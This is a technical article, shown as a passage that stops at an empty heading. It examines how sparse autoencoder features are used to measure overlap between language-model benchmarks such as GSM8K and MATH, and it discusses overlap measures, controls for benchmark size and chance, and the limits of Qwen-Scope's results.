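# Measuring overlap between benchmarks through shared sparse autoencoder features

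## Benchmarks, capabilities and sparse autoencoders

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, use benchmarks to compare models. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, and many test similar skills. A developer who already tests her models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, may wonder whether she would learn anything more by adding MATH, a set of competition problems.

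One way to measure the overlap between two benchmarks is to run a few dozen models on both and see whether the scores rise and fall together, but that takes a lot of computing. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) proposes running the questions through a single model and examining its internal activity instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that splits this activity into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If two benchmarks activate mostly the same features, they may test mostly the same things. With M models and N questions, comparing scores takes M × N runs, while comparing features takes only about N because one model processes each question once.

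### What a benchmark measures

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) represents a benchmark as a triple of inputs, reference answers and a scoring function. A suite is a set of benchmarks that a developer runs together. The paper's main suite has ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, Natural Questions for factuality, WinoGrande for reasoning and BBQ for social bias.

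Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and that they care about its score on any particular mathematics benchmark only as evidence of that ability. The score can be poor evidence because a model may have seen the test questions during training, annotators may have marked wrong answers as correct, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift performance considerably.

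Psychologists have faced this problem for much longer, because personality traits can't be observed directly either. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 445 language-model benchmarks. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

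Three parts of construct validity bear on whether two benchmarks overlap.

- **Content validity** is the degree to which the questions cover all the important aspects of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its authors chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from it is a poor guide to how models handle large numbers, where they struggle.
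- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other tests of the same ability. If models that do well on GSM8K also do well on MATH, that counts in favour of both.
- **Discriminant validity** is the absence of such agreement with tests of other abilities. If the same models come out in the same order on a history quiz, the mathematics score may reflect something much more general than mathematics.

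Evidence on these points is often missing. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 per cent compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena. A comparison method that needs few resources could help fill this gap.

Whether a second benchmark adds anything also depends on what the developer wants from it. A developer who wants breadth should look for low overlap, but one who wants a firmer estimate of a single ability may benefit from high overlap, provided the questions do not share the same mistakes. Kearns argues for using many mathematics benchmarks at once, despite the faults in each, because by the law of large numbers the combined estimate should be better than any single one. By that reasoning, a second benchmark that tests exactly the same ability is still worth having. I think this holds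 only if the benchmarks' errors are reasonably independent, though, and 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks in the review reused data from existing ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and it carries the results of earlier layers to later ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and an SAE takes these vectors as input.

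The individual numbers in a model's internal activity are hard to interpret. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) cites several lines of evidence that much of this activity consists of sums of a few meaningful directions, but nobody knows in advance which directions those are. An SAE is trained to find them from examples. *Gemma Scope* calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model really uses. Most work on benchmarks calls them "features" or "concepts", which makes the distinction easy to forget.

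The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* of *d* numbers and calculates a score for each of *m* features, where *m* is much larger than *d*. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all the scores to zero, producing the sparse code *z*. Each feature has its own direction, which is also a vector of *d* numbers. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*. During training, an optimiser adjusts the encoder and decoder to make *x̂* as close as possible to *x*.

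In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with *m* for the number of features, the equations are:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder's matrix, with one row per feature, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder's matrix, with one column per feature, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The Top-k rule keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses how many features may be active. Earlier SAEs instead used an L1 penalty on the total size of the scores, which produced sparse codes but also shrank the nonzero scores.

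An invented example with *d* = 3, *m* = 4 and *k* = 2 shows the arithmetic. Leave the offset at zero, let the four features point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. For the activation vector (3, 5, 6) the scores are 3, 5, 6 and 5.8. Top-k keeps features 3 and 4, so the sparse code is (0, 0, 6, 5.8), and the decoder returns

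6 × (0, 0, 1) + 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.48, 4.64, 6).

The squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. With *k* = 1, only feature 3 would remain and the squared error would be 3² + 5² = 34.

Feature 4 was kept with a score of 5.8, while feature 2 was dropped with a score of 5. A record of only the active features, {3, 4}, doesn't show how close feature 2 came. An inactive feature in a Top-k SAE may therefore have ranked 51st when the limit was 50. Under the JumpReLU rule, which Lieberum and colleagues used, each feature has its own learned threshold, and any number of features can be active on a given token.

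The loss depends only on how well the SAE rebuilds the activation vector. It has no term for whether the model answers a question correctly or which ability the question requires, so experiments are needed to show whether features match abilities.

An SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations is also incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. A count of shared features misses whatever the SAE fails to capture. Some features also go dead during training, meaning that they stop activating. In the same tests, up to 90 per cent of features went dead without countermeasures, but the researchers reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE. The size of an SAE's dictionary (the full set of features it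 has learned) can therefore overstate how many features are in use.

### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it activates most strongly, give them to another language model, and ask for a short description of what they have in common. This takes little enough compute to do for tens of thousands of features. Without these descriptions, researchers could not interpret the results of a benchmark comparison.

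Gao and colleagues warn that feature labels tend to be too broad. They cite a feature from earlier work that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" still scored high for interpretability, because the score depended mostly on whether the label covered the true cases and little on whether it also covered false ones. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Labels are also based on the strongest activations, so they may poorly describe the weak ones, which a benchmark comparison includes if it counts every active feature.

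### The released collections

Training SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so studies of benchmarks mostly use SAEs that others have released. Three releases are the most relevant to measuring benchmark overlap.

| Release | Models | Location | Features per dictionary | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
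| Gemma Scope, from Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few layers of 27B | Residual stream and, for 2B and 9B, the two sublayers of each layer | About 16K to 1 million | Varies by token |
| Goodfire's SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Layer 19 | About 65K | About 91 |

The Qwen Team released 14 groups of SAEs, two for each model, with a separate SAE for every layer. The widest SAEs are for the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any given token. Only a tiny part of an SAE's dictionary is active on any one token, about 0.15 per cent for 50 features out of 32K and about 0.08 per cent for 100 out of 128K (calculated from the published sizes). The team reports that almost all of its SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features.

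Gemma Scope is larger, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features in its main release, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of those features to overlap. Bohacek and colleagues used one of the smaller SAEs, with about 16,384 features, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They applied it to the instruction-tuned model, but the Gemma Scope team trained its 2B SAEs on the base model, so the fit may be a little worse than in the published quality figures.

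For their main results, Bohacek and colleagues used the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) gives the layer and the number of active features. The size in the table comes from Bohacek and colleagues' appendix, although elsewhere in the paper they count only somewhat more than 45,000 concepts for the same SAE. Goodfire states on its model card that it trained the SAE on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and removed toxic features before the release. A comparison of two toxicity benchmarks with this SAE could therefore miss some of the features they share.

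In all three collections, each dictionary is specific to one location in one model. Feature 500 in one SAE does not correspond to feature 500 in another, and even a second training run on the same data can produce a partly different set of features.

### The micro-capability assumption

The Qwen Team links shared features to shared abilities by proposing that each active feature is "interpretable as a 'micro-capability'", and that the set of features a benchmark activates is therefore a compact fingerprint of what the benchmark tests. If so, counting features is close to counting abilities. But a feature might instead mark a topic, a turn of phrase or the layout of the text.

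Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features clearly represent something other than a capability. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a Llama 3.1 8B feature automatically labelled "possessive forms of nouns". Among the ten features that Bohacek and colleagues found most prominent across their benchmark suite, one has a label about English Premier League football and another marks the boundary of a new conversation. A different Llama feature has a label about adjusting image contrast, although the model handles only text. The researchers looked at the passages that activated it and found metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. This suggests that the model had learned to represent writing about image editing rather than how to edit an image.

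Bohacek and colleagues decline to infer capability from concept activation, under the heading "Concept Activation Is Not Capability". They judge ability only by benchmark scores, and use the features to identify which concepts are associated with good and bad scores. The Qwen Team makes the stronger claim, which is more attractive because it would allow benchmarks to be compared by their features alone, without any scores.

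The team illustrates redundancy with two problems that also show why the claim is hard to settle by inspection. In the GSM8K problem, Candy has 150 spools of thread in four colours, and the solver has to find what percentage are blue. In the MATH problem, Gina has ten pairs of socks in three colours, and the solver has to find what percentage are red. Both require turning a ratio into a percentage. A feature for that operation should be active on both problems, but so should a feature for coloured household objects and one for the phrase "What percent of her". Telling these features apart would require a problem with the same ratio in bare symbols, where only the operation feature should be active, and a question about Gina's socks that involves no calculation, where the operation feature should be inactive.

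## How shared features are counted, and what size and chance contribute

The shared-feature count is the number of features that both benchmarks activate, regardless of what those features represent. Changing either the researcher's definition of an active feature or the number of questions in each benchmark can change the count a great deal.

### From questions to footprints

*Qwen-Scope* compares two benchmarks as follows.

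1. Run a question through the model and take the activation vector at one chosen layer.
2. Encode the vector with the SAE for that layer and note which features score above zero.
3. Repeat this for every question in the benchmark and pool the results, keeping each feature once. The pooled set is the benchmark's feature footprint.
4. Build the second benchmark's footprint with the same model, layer and SAE, and count the features that both footprints contain.

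In symbols, with $z_j(x)$ for the score of feature *j* on question *x*, the active set of one question and the footprint of a benchmark *D* are:

$$F(x) = \{\, j : z_j(x) > 0 \,\}, \qquad F(D) = \bigcup_{x \in D} F(x)$$

In an invented example, an SAE keeps two features per question. Benchmark A has three questions, which activate features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 4}. Benchmark B has five, which activate {1, 2}, {3, 5}, {2, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 10}. A's footprint has four features (1 to 4), and B's has nine (1 to 10 except 4). They share features 1, 2 and 3. There are several ways to measure overlap from these footprints.

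| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment of A in B | $\lvert F(A) \cap F(B) \rvert \,/\, \lvert F(A) \rvert$ | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Containment of B in A | $\lvert F(A) \cap F(B) \rvert \,/\, \lvert F(B) \rvert$ | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Min-normalised overlap | $\lvert F(A) \cap F(B) \rvert \,/\, \min(\lvert F(A) \rvert, \lvert F(B) \rvert)$ | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Jaccard index | $\lvert F(A) \cap F(B) \rvert \,/\, \lvert F(A) \cup F(B) \rvert$ | 3/10 = 0.30 |

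The Qwen Team uses containment, which it calls asymmetric overlap, to measure how much of one benchmark another already covers. It uses min-normalised overlap where it needs a single number for each pair of benchmarks. Elsewhere in its report, the team uses the Jaccard index to compare the features that mark toxic text in different languages.

These measures treat size differently. Min-normalised overlap equals the larger of the two containments, so a tiny benchmark whose features all appear in a huge one scores 1. The Jaccard index can't exceed the size of the smaller footprint divided by the size of the larger. Even if B had contained all of A, the index would have been only 4/9, or 0.44.

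The two containments have the same numerator, so dividing one by the other leaves the ratio of the footprints' sizes, here 9/4. Once we know one containment, the other adds only this ratio, so the asymmetry between them reflects only a difference in size.

### Which activity counts

Researchers who count active features have made quite different choices about what to measure. In *Model Utility Law*, Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025) build the same kind of union, though they don't compare benchmarks with each other. Their Model Utilization Index is the share of a model's neurons, or of its SAE features, that a set of tasks activates. They interpret it as the effort the model spends on the tasks.

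| Work | Text | Tokens read | When a feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope*, benchmark comparison | Question | Last one only | Any score above zero |
| *Qwen-Scope*, toxicity classifier | Text to classify | All | Above zero on any token |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Question | All, averaged | In proportion to its average score |
| Cao and colleagues, SAE version | Model's answer | Each step of the answer | Among the top 50 in its layer |

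The choice of tokens strongly affects the count. With a Top-k SAE that keeps 50 features per token, an 80-token word problem contributes at most 50 features if we read only the last token, but up to 4,000 if we read them all. Long questions therefore tend to have larger footprints under the any-token rule. Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's score over the tokens so that long questions don't dominate their statistics. This works for weighted scores, but it wouldn't change the plain set of features that the any-token rule gives. Scores are never negative, so a feature's average is above zero exactly when the feature is active on at least one token.

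The last token is a good one to read because only its vector can reflect the whole question. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The model also uses the last vector to predict the first token of the answer. Reading only the last token may also leave out some of the surface detail that an overlap measure should ignore. For example, a feature for socks may be active in the middle of the problem about Gina's socks but inactive by the end.

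The last token may not belong to the question. Evaluation prompts often end with fixed text, such as "Answer:" or a marker that opens the model's turn. The features active on that token may represent the template, or the kind of answer that should follow, such as a letter, a number or a line of code. A multiple-choice law test and a multiple-choice chemistry test could share all of these features. Section 4 of *Qwen-Scope*, which contains the benchmark comparison, doesn't give the prompt format, so it's hard to judge how much these shared features contribute to its results.

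The effect of a template also depends on how features are counted. If 20 of the 50 features active on every question come from the template, two unrelated benchmarks would appear at least 40 per cent alike under any measure weighted by frequency. A union counts each feature only once, so 20 shared features make little difference to footprints of several thousand. A union could be distorted more by template features that vary between questions, such as a few hundred for different sorts of numerical answer. A researcher could check for this by running the same questions under two templates and measuring how much the footprint changes.

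The layer matters too, and section 4 doesn't name it either. In the toxicity study, the Qwen Team counted the toxicity features that pairs of languages shared at each layer, and found the most in the middle layers. Overlap between benchmarks could vary with depth in the same way.

In a Top-k SAE, *k* limits how many features per token can count as active under the "above zero" rule. The Qwen Team's SAEs with *k* = 100 allow up to twice as many as those with *k* = 50. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar choice when they applied the Model Utilization Index to the neurons of mixture-of-experts models. They kept the top 0.08, 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of neurons in each layer. In Qwen3-30B, moving from the strictest to the loosest setting raised the active share from 6.2 to 11.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 23.4 to 36.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across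 many subjects. GSM8K's active share therefore rose from 26 to 32 per cent of MMLU's (calculated from these figures), with no change in the questions.

The rankings changed very little, with rank correlations above 0.99 between these settings and the standard one. Changing the definition of an important neuron had a bigger effect. By default, Ying and colleagues score a neuron by how much it promotes the token the model goes on to produce. When they used the raw activation instead, the rank correlation with the original results fell to 0.74. In their table for raw activations, two DeepSeek models have lower active shares than OpenAI's GPT-OSS on all four benchmarks tested, which contradicts their statement that GPT-OSS still had the lowest share among models of its scale. I expect benchmark comparisons to be similarly sensitive to how importance is defined, because an SAE feature can be strongly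 active but have little influence on the answer.

A set also gives the same weight to a feature active on one question in 5,000 as to a feature active on all of them. One alternative is to count activations instead of features. In the invented example, A's questions produce six activations, five of them on features in B's footprint, so a weighted containment would be 0.83 instead of 0.75. In the other direction, four of the ten activations from B's questions are on features in A's footprint, so it would be 0.40 instead of 0.33. Bohacek and colleagues' coverage score also takes account of the strength of each activation. Another option is to set a minimum frequency. When Ying and colleagues looked for the experts (the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model) that matter for a benchmark, they kept only those active on at least 60 per cent of its questions.

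Finally, the researcher can read the model's internal state during the question or during its answer. The model does some of the work on a word problem while writing out the solution, and a feature for converting a ratio to a percentage may become active only then. Cao and colleagues read the internal state before each token of the answer. This captures more of the work, but the model has to generate full answers, up to 1,024 tokens in most of their tests, which reduces the saving in computation that makes feature comparison attractive. The features then also depend on how this model solves the problem, whereas a comparison of benchmarks should ideally depend only on the questions.

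Cao and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and found no significant difference in how many neurons or SAE features the two groups activated. They take this as a sign that the index is reliable. It also means that the size of a footprint doesn't show whether the model has the ability in question.

### Why footprints grow with more questions

The Qwen Team describes a footprint's growth with a coverage curve. Take a random subset *S* of *n* questions from benchmark *D*, and calculate what share of the full footprint it reaches. The curve gives the average of this share over all subsets of that size:

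$$c_n = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\ |S| = n}\left[\frac{|F(S)|}{|F(D)|}\right]$$

For the invented benchmark A, one question activates half of the features in the footprint, two activate 83 per cent on average, and three activate all of them. B's curve rises through 22, 43, 63, 82 and 100 per cent as the number of questions goes from one to five. When a curve flattens early, most of the later questions activate only features that earlier ones already activated.

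The team turns the curve into a single measure, feature redundancy. It averages $c_n$ over all subset sizes and multiplies the result by the number of questions divided by the size of the footprint. This simplifies to:

$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n}{|F(D)|}$$

A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.35, so A is more redundant. The correction for footprint size is needed because two curves can have the same shape even when one benchmark activates 1,000 features and the other 2,000.

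It's easy to see why the curve always rises. Suppose feature *j* is active on a share $p_j$ of the questions from some source. The chance that *n* independent questions all miss it is $(1-p_j)^n$, so the expected size of the footprint is:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_n| = \sum_j \left[1 - (1-p_j)^n\right]$$

Each extra question can only add to this sum, and on average it adds less than the one before. Common features appear almost immediately, while rare ones keep appearing as the number of questions increases. Footprints from the same source therefore grow with the number of questions, but at most proportionally.

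To check whether a footprint is still growing, we can divide the number of features that are active on exactly one question by the number of questions. This estimates how many new features the last question added. In benchmark A, features 3 and 4 each occur once, which gives 2/3 of a new feature per question. In B, eight features occur once, which gives 1.6. If this number is well above zero in a real benchmark, the footprint's size partly depends on how many questions the benchmark has.

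The number of neurons a set of questions activates depends on the variety of the questions as well as how many there are. Cao and colleagues drew samples of 600, 900 and 1,200 questions from mathematics alone, from mathematics and coding, and from mathematics, coding and general tasks. At a fixed sample size, the share of active neurons in Llama 3.1 8B rose with each added field. The increase was small when coding was added to mathematics and large when the more dissimilar general tasks were added. About 600 questions from all three fields activated as many neurons as 1,200 from one. Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment on mixture-of-experts models and found that 600 questions from three fields matched 900 from one.

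These experiments also help rule out length and difficulty as explanations. In both studies, splitting the samples into longer and shorter ones made little difference. Cao and colleagues also varied the difficulty of MATH questions and found that the hardest level alone activated a smaller share of neurons than an even mix of all five levels. So a large footprint seems to come from variety, at least when researchers measure activations on the generated answer. Length may matter more for methods that use every token of the question.

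Most of this evidence is about neurons, but Cao and colleagues report similar trends with SAE features. They also give the share of SAE features across all layers that each whole benchmark activates. The table leaves out their results for BIG-Bench Hard because they excluded tasks with long prompts from the SAE analysis.

| Benchmark | Questions | Active features, Llama 3.1 8B | Active features, Gemma 2 9B |
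|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.40% | 0.37% |
| MBPP (coding) | 500 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,172 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 14,042 | 13.0% | 9.6% |

For both models, the rank correlation between the number of questions and the share of active features is 0.83 (calculated from the table), which is high, though six benchmarks are very few. The exceptions show that variety also matters. ARC-Challenge has fewer questions than GSM8K but activates nearly twice as many features, which makes sense because a science exam is more varied than a set of similar word problems. Footprint size therefore depends on both how many questions a benchmark has and how varied they are, and a single count can't separate the two.

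### What chance alone can produce

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of questions can distort a comparison. A source of questions has 100 common features, each active on 10 per cent of questions, and 10,000 rare features, each active on 0.01 per cent. All the features are independent of each other. We draw one benchmark of 1,000 questions and another of 10,000. Because both come from this source, they test the same things.

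Both benchmarks almost certainly activate all 100 common features. In the smaller benchmark, each rare feature has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent, of appearing at least once, which gives about 952 rare features and a footprint of 1,052. In the larger one, the chance is about 63 per cent, so the footprint is about 6,421 features. The probability that a rare feature appears in both is 0.095 × 0.632, or about 6 per cent, so the benchmarks share about 602 rare features and 100 common ones, or 702 in total.

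| Questions in each sample | Shared features | Containment of the first in the second | Containment of the second in the first | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 191 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 702 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 4,096 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Neither benchmark is broader than the other, but the larger one has had more chances to activate rare features, so the middle row on its own can make it seem to cover most of what the smaller one tests and much more. Asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that one benchmark subsumes another.

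The other rows show that even two samples of equal size from one source can have a low overlap, and that the overlap depends heavily on how many questions they contain. The number of questions also affects the Jaccard index and feature redundancy, which would be about 0.53 for the smaller benchmark and 0.92 for the larger. That difference is reasonable if the aim is to find how many questions a developer can drop, but it gives no information about the benchmarks' content.

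Most of the trouble comes from counting rare features as equal to common ones. An average question in this model activates 11 features, 10 of them common. Rare features account for 9 per cent of the activity but 90 per cent of the smaller footprint. If we count activations instead, 92 per cent of the larger benchmark's activity falls on features in the smaller footprint, and 97 per cent of the smaller benchmark's activity on features in the larger one. The asymmetry almost disappears, and the two benchmarks look as similar as they really are. But weighting by activations can give common features too much influence, because a shared template or common punctuation could easily dominate the measure.

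I chose the numbers in this model to make the effect visible. Features in a real SAE tend to occur together and vary widely in frequency, so the distortion there could be smaller or larger. This doesn't mean that any particular pair of real benchmarks differs only in size.

Size alone probably can't explain the best-known example. *Qwen-Scope* gives containments of 0.63 for GSM8K in MATH and 0.10 for MATH in GSM8K, which imply that MATH's footprint is about six times as large. By the counts in Cao and colleagues' table, MATH has only 3.8 times as many questions. Adding questions from the same source can't make a footprint grow faster than the number of questions, so if the Qwen Team used both test sets in full, MATH must also have activated more varied features.

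The ratio of MATH's footprint to GSM8K's seems to depend a lot on the procedure. Cao and colleagues found that MATH activates only 1.05 times as many SAE features as GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4 times as many in Gemma 2 9B. They used different models and SAEs, read answers instead of questions, and pooled all the layers, so the gap from the earlier result has several possible causes. I suspect last-token reading is one of them, because many GSM8K questions end by asking "how many" or "how much", while the solutions involve all sorts of objects and situations.

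### Controls for size and chance

The simplest control is to draw the same number of questions, say 1,000, at random from each benchmark, calculate the overlap, and average the result over many draws. Any remaining asymmetry then reflects how varied the questions are rather than how many there are. If the method reads every token, the samples should also have similar total lengths. Both Cao and colleagues and Ying and colleagues used equal samples in their experiments on variety, but they compared the sizes of the unions, not their overlap.

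Using samples of equal size doesn't establish what counts as a high overlap. In the chance model, two samples of 1,000 from the same source have a containment of only 0.18. A researcher who found 0.18 between two real benchmarks might conclude that they are almost unrelated, even though they overlap as much as two samples from the same source would.

Split-half overlap is the overlap between two random halves of one benchmark. It shows how much overlap to expect between two sets of questions that test the same things. One half is then compared with an equal number of questions from a second benchmark, because the expected overlap changes with the number of questions. If the halves have a containment of 0.40 in each other, and one half has a containment of 0.36 in those questions, the second benchmark shares about 90 per cent as much as it plausibly could. If the halves have a containment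 of 0.90 in each other, the same 0.36 would point to a real difference between the benchmarks.

Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20 per cent of every benchmark's questions, and the scores for individual concepts hardly changed. On Llama, the standard deviation was 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. However, any two runs share about 80 per cent of their questions, so their results are bound to be similar. The check shows that the scores don't depend on a small group of questions, but it doesn't measure how much two separate sets of questions from the same benchmark would overlap.

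A third control deals with features that are active on almost any text. Two benchmarks will share features for full stops, question marks and the start of a conversation whatever they test. To estimate this effect, a researcher could record how often each feature is active on a large sample of ordinary text, replace each feature in the first footprint with a random one of similar frequency, and count how many of the replacements fall in the second footprint. Repeating this gives the overlap that frequency alone would produce, and only the excess over it is evidence of specific shared content. In the chance model there would be no excess, even though both samples come from the same source, because that model has no specific content to share. The researcher should therefore report this baseline with the split-half figure, which estimates the overlap to expect from two versions of the same test.

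A study of mixture-of-experts models by Ying and colleagues shows how much always-active components can add to overlap. Some of these models have a few shared experts that process every token, alongside many others that the model selects as needed. In a small DeepSeek-V2 model, shared experts made up 25 per cent of the experts that were consistently active on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They made up 91 per cent of those that were consistently active on all three of GSM8K, the coding benchmark MBPP and the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. Most of the overlap between the three benchmarks therefore came from experts that are active on any input. The effect may well be weaker for SAE features, which are much more specific than experts, but nobody can tell without measuring it.

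Section 4 of *Qwen-Scope* reports none of these controls for its benchmark comparison, and the main texts of the other three papers do not describe a split-half or frequency-matched overlap between benchmarks. The controls take little compute. Once a researcher has recorded the active features for each question, equal samples and split halves need no further model runs, and the frequency baseline needs only one pass over some ordinary text.

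The Qwen Team's own toxicity study used a method better suited to comparing benchmarks. For each language, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples and ranked features by how much more often they were active on the toxic ones. Features that are active on all text drop out because they are about as frequent in both groups. The team then compared languages by the Jaccard index of their top ten features, so every set had the same size. A researcher could compare what is distinctive about each benchmark in the same way, ranking features by how much more often they are active on its questions than on other text in the same prompt format. The result would depend on how many top features the researcher kept, and it would ignore the rare features that make up most of a footprint.

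## Measured overlap between benchmarks and its match with model scores

Section 4 of *Qwen-Scope* contains the main measurements of feature overlap between named benchmarks. The Qwen Team compared all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, then checked whether pairs that share many features also give models similar scores. The section describes one panel of 26 pre-trained checkpoints (saved copies of models), which differ in training length and data mixture.

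The section doesn't name the model, layer or SAE used to process the questions. This makes the figures hard to reproduce, and it's unclear whether another of the team's 14 groups of SAEs would give similar results.

The eight benchmarks that the team discusses are very different in size. The table gives the size of each standard test set.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 |
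| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5,000 |
| TheoremQA | University problems that require a theorem | 800 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in 14 fields | 12,032 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines | 26,529 |
| MBPP | Short Python problems for beginners | 500 |
| EvalPlus | HumanEval and MBPP problems with stricter tests | Based on HumanEval's 164 and MBPP |
| MultiPL-E | Existing Python problems in other programming languages | Varies with the languages and source |

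### Patterns in the overlap matrix

As noted above, MATH's footprint contains 63 per cent of GSM8K's, but GSM8K's contains only 10 per cent of MATH's, so MATH's footprint is about 6.3 times as large (between 6.0 and 6.7, allowing for rounding). If GSM8K's footprint has size 1, the two footprints together have size 1 + 6.3 − 0.63 = 6.67, and the Jaccard index is 0.63/6.67, or about 0.09. The overlap between the two benchmarks is therefore 63, 10 or 9 per cent, depending on the measure.

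The Qwen Team concludes that competition mathematics largely includes elementary mathematics, but not the other way round. This is plausible, and most people who have seen the two benchmarks would probably have guessed it. But the low figure for how much of MATH's footprint GSM8K contains adds little support, because MATH's footprint is 6.3 times as large. Even if every GSM8K feature were shared, GSM8K would contain only about 16 per cent of MATH's footprint. The claim that MATH goes far beyond GSM8K therefore depends entirely on the sizes of the footprints.

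Those sizes depend on more than the breadth of mathematics covered. MATH also has more questions, and because the method reads only the last token, MATH's notation and the varied endings of its questions may enlarge its footprint.

The 63 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it has no baseline. A useful one would be 5,000 questions on another subject, such as law. If those contained 55 per cent of GSM8K's footprint, most of the overlap with MATH would have little to do with mathematics, whereas a figure of 15 per cent would make the team's interpretation much more plausible.

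The code benchmarks, EvalPlus, MBPP and MultiPL-E, form a cluster with high overlap. The team presents this as a sign that the features capture something sensible about programming. But the benchmarks also have some programming problems in common. EvalPlus takes problems from HumanEval and MBPP and adds tests to catch wrong solutions. *MultiPL-E* (2022) describes compilers that translate HumanEval and MBPP problems from Python into 18 other programming languages. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Multilingual Code Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a MultiPL-E test set made up only of translated HumanEval problems, which would overlap with EvalPlus but not with MBPP.

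If two benchmarks contain the same problems, their measured overlap should be high, but a search for duplicate text would also find those problems. The overlap could also come from the code benchmarks' shared format, since they present problems in much the same way, with a function name, a description and a few example tests, whatever algorithm is needed. To separate these explanations, a researcher could remove the shared problems and compare the rest with code that isn't part of a programming problem.

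In the third pattern, two broad knowledge benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, each contain between 56 and 68 per cent of TheoremQA's footprint. The team describes this as broad benchmarks subsuming a specialised one, but "subsume" is a strong word when 32 to 44 per cent of TheoremQA's features lie outside each of them.

Size is an obvious alternative explanation, because MMLU-Pro has 15 times as many questions as TheoremQA and SuperGPQA has 33 times as many. Topic is another, because the 800 questions that *TheoremQA* (2023) introduced cover mathematics, physics, electrical engineering, computer science and finance, and any broad set of university exam questions will touch on the same subjects. Benchmarks can share subjects without testing the same skills, since a question can mention a theorem without requiring anyone to apply it.

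MMLU-Pro also contains some of TheoremQA's own questions. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe adding problems from TheoremQA and two other sources to questions from MMLU. They made the TheoremQA problems multiple-choice by having GPT-4-Turbo write wrong answers. The two versions of a problem may activate rather different features at the last token, because one ends with the problem and the other may end with a list of options. This difference in format probably lowers the overlap, which makes it a little more impressive than the figures for code.

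### Comparing overlap with scores

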